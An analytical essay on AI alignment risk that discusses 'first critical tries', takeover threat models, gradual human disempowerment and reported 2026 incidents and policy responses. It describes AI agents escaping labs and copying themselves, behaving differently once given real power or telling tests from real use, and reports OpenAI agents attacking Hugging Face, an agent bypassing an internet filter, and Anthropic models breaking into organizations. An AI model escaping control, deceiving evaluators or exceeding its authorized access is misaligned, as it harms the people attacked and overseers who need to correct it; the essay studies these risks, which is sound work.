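One of Barnett's examples, an asteroid heading for Earth, helps to answer his objection that "one-shot" adds nothing if it only means irreversible. A participant in the discussion noted that if a mission to deflect the asteroid fails early enough, people can send another. But if they build a shield close to Earth, they won't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives. Extinction is irreversible in both cases, but only the shield has to work the first time. "One-shot" therefore describes when people learn that a plan has failed, but not how hard the problem is.

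Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes facing a critical try from being likely to fail it. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try if the bottle might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, as with the moon landing, which worked because engineers had first learned enough in similar conditions where less was at stake. A first critical try is therefore much more alarming if people can't learn enough beforehand, but the claim that they can't needs its own argument.

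He also distinguishes four situations in which AI agents could disempower humanity. The time available for correction differs greatly between them:

| What it would take to disempower humanity | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One agent acts alone | Keeping every agent weaker than the rest of the world |
| Several agents coordinate | Also blocking secret communication between agents |
| Several agents seek power separately within a short time | Blocking communication is not enough, because a shared crisis could set them all off |
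| Several agents seek power separately over a long time | Dealing with each agent before the next one acts |

Gradual change helps most when failures are spread out over time. For example, one agent might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated agent might later do the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have contained the first before the second begins, but if they are a few days apart, people may have to fight both at once. Gradual change helps much less if one agent can win alone, and Carlsmith adds that people wouldn't necessarily know when that had become possible.

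### How much lessons transfer

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accused Yudkowsky of blurring the two claims. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied that people could learn something, but doubted that they could learn enough.

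Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who had made a similar criticism in 2022, clarified his view in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He accepts that there will be critical tries and that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he thinks preparation with weaker systems could lower that chance substantially. Researchers could study those systems' faults, use them to do safety research, and strengthen the world's defences. The benefit would depend on how much time people had, how well they used it, and how closely the weaker systems resembled the stronger ones. He and another participant, Ryan, concluded that their disagreement with Yudkowsky was quantitative.

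Yudkowsky expects little of what people learn from weak AI to apply to stronger AI, because they can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill them. An AI that reasons well will know whether it could win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The person may repay the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing, and still steal the billion.

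Kokotajlo treats the "first" in "first critical try" as a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when no earlier rocket has reached space is much more of a first try than sending a crew to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip. He expects the critical AI system to differ from the systems people have tested. It may have a new design and, unlike a rocket, it may be able to tell a test from the real thing. Its views may also change when thousands of copies begin to work and argue together, which an afternoon's test of one copy wouldn't reveal.

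If an agent passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, its failure rate is very probably below 0.3 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent behaves differently once it has real power, and that it would then have a 50 percent chance of failing. The overall risk is at least 5 percent, and another million tests of the same kind would not lower it. Researchers would need evidence about the agent's motives, perhaps from examining its internal activity.

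One participant placed much of their remaining hope in methods that could catch a failure before it became critical. Another replied that a company which caught a fault would fix only that fault and keep going, because it feared its competitors.

Barnett and colleagues argue that ordinary trial and error already works. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched for problems and fixed them in later versions. *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI systems to hostile dragons, which will burn their captors once they are adults, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

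Their record of GPT models is evidence that lessons transfer from one system to the next, at least among systems that can't overpower anyone, but it doesn't show how much would transfer to a system that can. They also argue that people should be able to keep adjusting AI unless it goes instantly from weak to unstoppable. The fall of France suggests a stricter condition, that AI must change more slowly than people can correct their mistakes.

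### Several critical tries in a row

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help to build the next, and a trustworthy generation might still build a misaligned one. If there were only one try and no other problems besides the usual optimism, he would put the chance of success at about two-thirds. Two independent tries with those odds would both succeed only 44 percent of the time. For five, the chance is:

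(2/3)⁵ ≈ 13 percent

This assumes that nobody learns anything between tries. If each success teaches people enough to halve the risk next time, the five risks are 1/3, 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and 1/48, and the chance of surviving them all is about 48 percent. Other rates of learning give these results:

| Reduction in risk after each try | Chance of surviving five tries |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| A quarter | 31% |
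| Half | 48% |
| Three-quarters | 59% |
| Nine-tenths | 64% |

Learning between tries can't raise the chance of surviving all five above 67 percent, because it comes too late to reduce the one-in-three risk of the first try. Preparation with weaker systems can reduce that risk. If it lowered the first risk to one in ten, and each success then halved the risk as before, the overall chance of survival would be about 82 percent. This possible improvement is the strongest reason to care about the work Marks describes.

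If the tries never end, it isn't enough for each one to be safer than the last. With risks of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* tries is:

2 ÷ (*n* + 2)

The chance of survival is 29 percent after five tries and 2 percent after a hundred. If the risk halves with each try instead, the chance of survival levels off at about 47 percent. Marks and Kokotajlo both expect the series of tries to end, either in catastrophe or when AI systems become able to align their successors reliably.

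The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If they all used the same alignment method, and that method had a one-third chance of having a flaw that would show up on the first try, the chance of survival would be 67 percent whether there were five tries or fifty. Some apparent successes would also teach people nothing, because a patient misaligned agent would behave well too, and people might become more confident without good reason.

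Kokotajlo estimates that companies racing through an intelligence explosion under their current plans would fail 80 or 90 percent of the time. His overall estimate of the danger is lower, because governments might agree on rules that slow the race. He thinks a company might stop for a month to make its AI safer, but not for a year. In several war games at his organization, the AI Futures Project, the AI characters told their chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next model without more time, and the executives overruled them. War games are weak evidence about what real executives would do, but they illustrate how people could make a mistake even after identifying it.

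### Losing influence without a seizure

Mistakes can also become permanent without any agent seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two accounts of how this could happen.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe the gradual disempowerment of humans as AI systems overtake experts in many connected fields. Employers replace workers with AI, and then replace the people who make economic decisions. AI produces a growing share of culture, some of which exploits human weaknesses. Governments come to rely on AI systems that run the state effectively but leave citizens little room to take part.

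These changes can reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets 70 percent of its taxes from workers has a strong reason to listen to them, because a general strike would cut off most of its income. If AI companies come to pay 90 percent of the taxes, the government can more easily ignore a strike. It might then do less to protect the remaining jobs, which would weaken workers further.

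In a gradual transition, no single step has to look like a mistake. If an organization hands AI a tenth of its remaining human decisions each year, people will make 35 percent of the decisions after ten years and 12 percent after twenty. The number handed over falls every year, so the change may seem to be slowing down. After twenty years, few employees may know how to do the work themselves.

Kasirzadeh (2025) expects smaller harms to accumulate until society collapses. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks and biological threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each leaves society less able to cope with the others. Suppose a society can at first withstand a shock of size 100, but its resilience falls by 8 points each year. It would survive a shock of size 50 after six years, when its resilience is 52, but not after seven, when it is 44.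 A steady decline can therefore end in a sudden collapse that no AI agent planned.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, people mostly look on as they lose influence, although in the past people have often fought back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI in film and television. Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog in slowly heated water, but biologists say a real frog tries to get out.

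People might react even before superhuman AI exists. Jedlička argues that the expectation of superhuman AI could set off political conflict large enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity". Expectations can similarly cause a bank to fail, when enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the case of AI, a forecast of disempowerment could help prevent the disempowerment.

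He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies. If people in one country lost influence, people elsewhere could see what had gone wrong. But within each country, some people might become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their income, and defend the systems that others wanted to restrict.

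This is a good reason to expect resistance, but resistance often fails. Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry kept mechanizing. The screenwriters won limits on AI because studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of bargaining power, and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain any revolt.

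People may therefore also have limited time to resist. Suppose a general strike works only while people do at least 30 percent of essential work, and their share starts at 90 percent. They have twelve years to organize if their share falls by 5 points a year, but only four if it falls by 15.

Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. He uses historical cases to suggest possibilities, not to predict what AI will do. He accepts that disempowerment might proceed quietly for a long time before unrest or revolution broke out with little warning. People would then cause the sudden break in a gradual transition. A failed revolt could also strengthen the institutions it was meant to change.

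### Pauses, promises and laws in 2026

Developers corrected some mistakes in 2026, though not always quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

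On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models. OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eight weeks after the incident.

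Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

None of these incidents was a critical try, and both companies gave up time and work to deal with them. The stoppages that summer lasted weeks, which fits Kokotajlo's guess about how long a company would be willing to wait. The lessons seem to have transferred only in part. OpenAI's changes after July didn't prevent another escape in September, although one agent questioning a chatbot is much less serious than hundreds attacking a company.

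Anthropic had already weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy in force since 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Pausing would set the company back most in a close race, which is also when developers are most tempted to take risks.

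Other promises became stronger in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord could expose mistakes that a company would prefer to ignore, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

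Binding rules have come more slowly. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. As adopted in 2024, the act lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market and fine it for refusing. But withdrawing a product would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.
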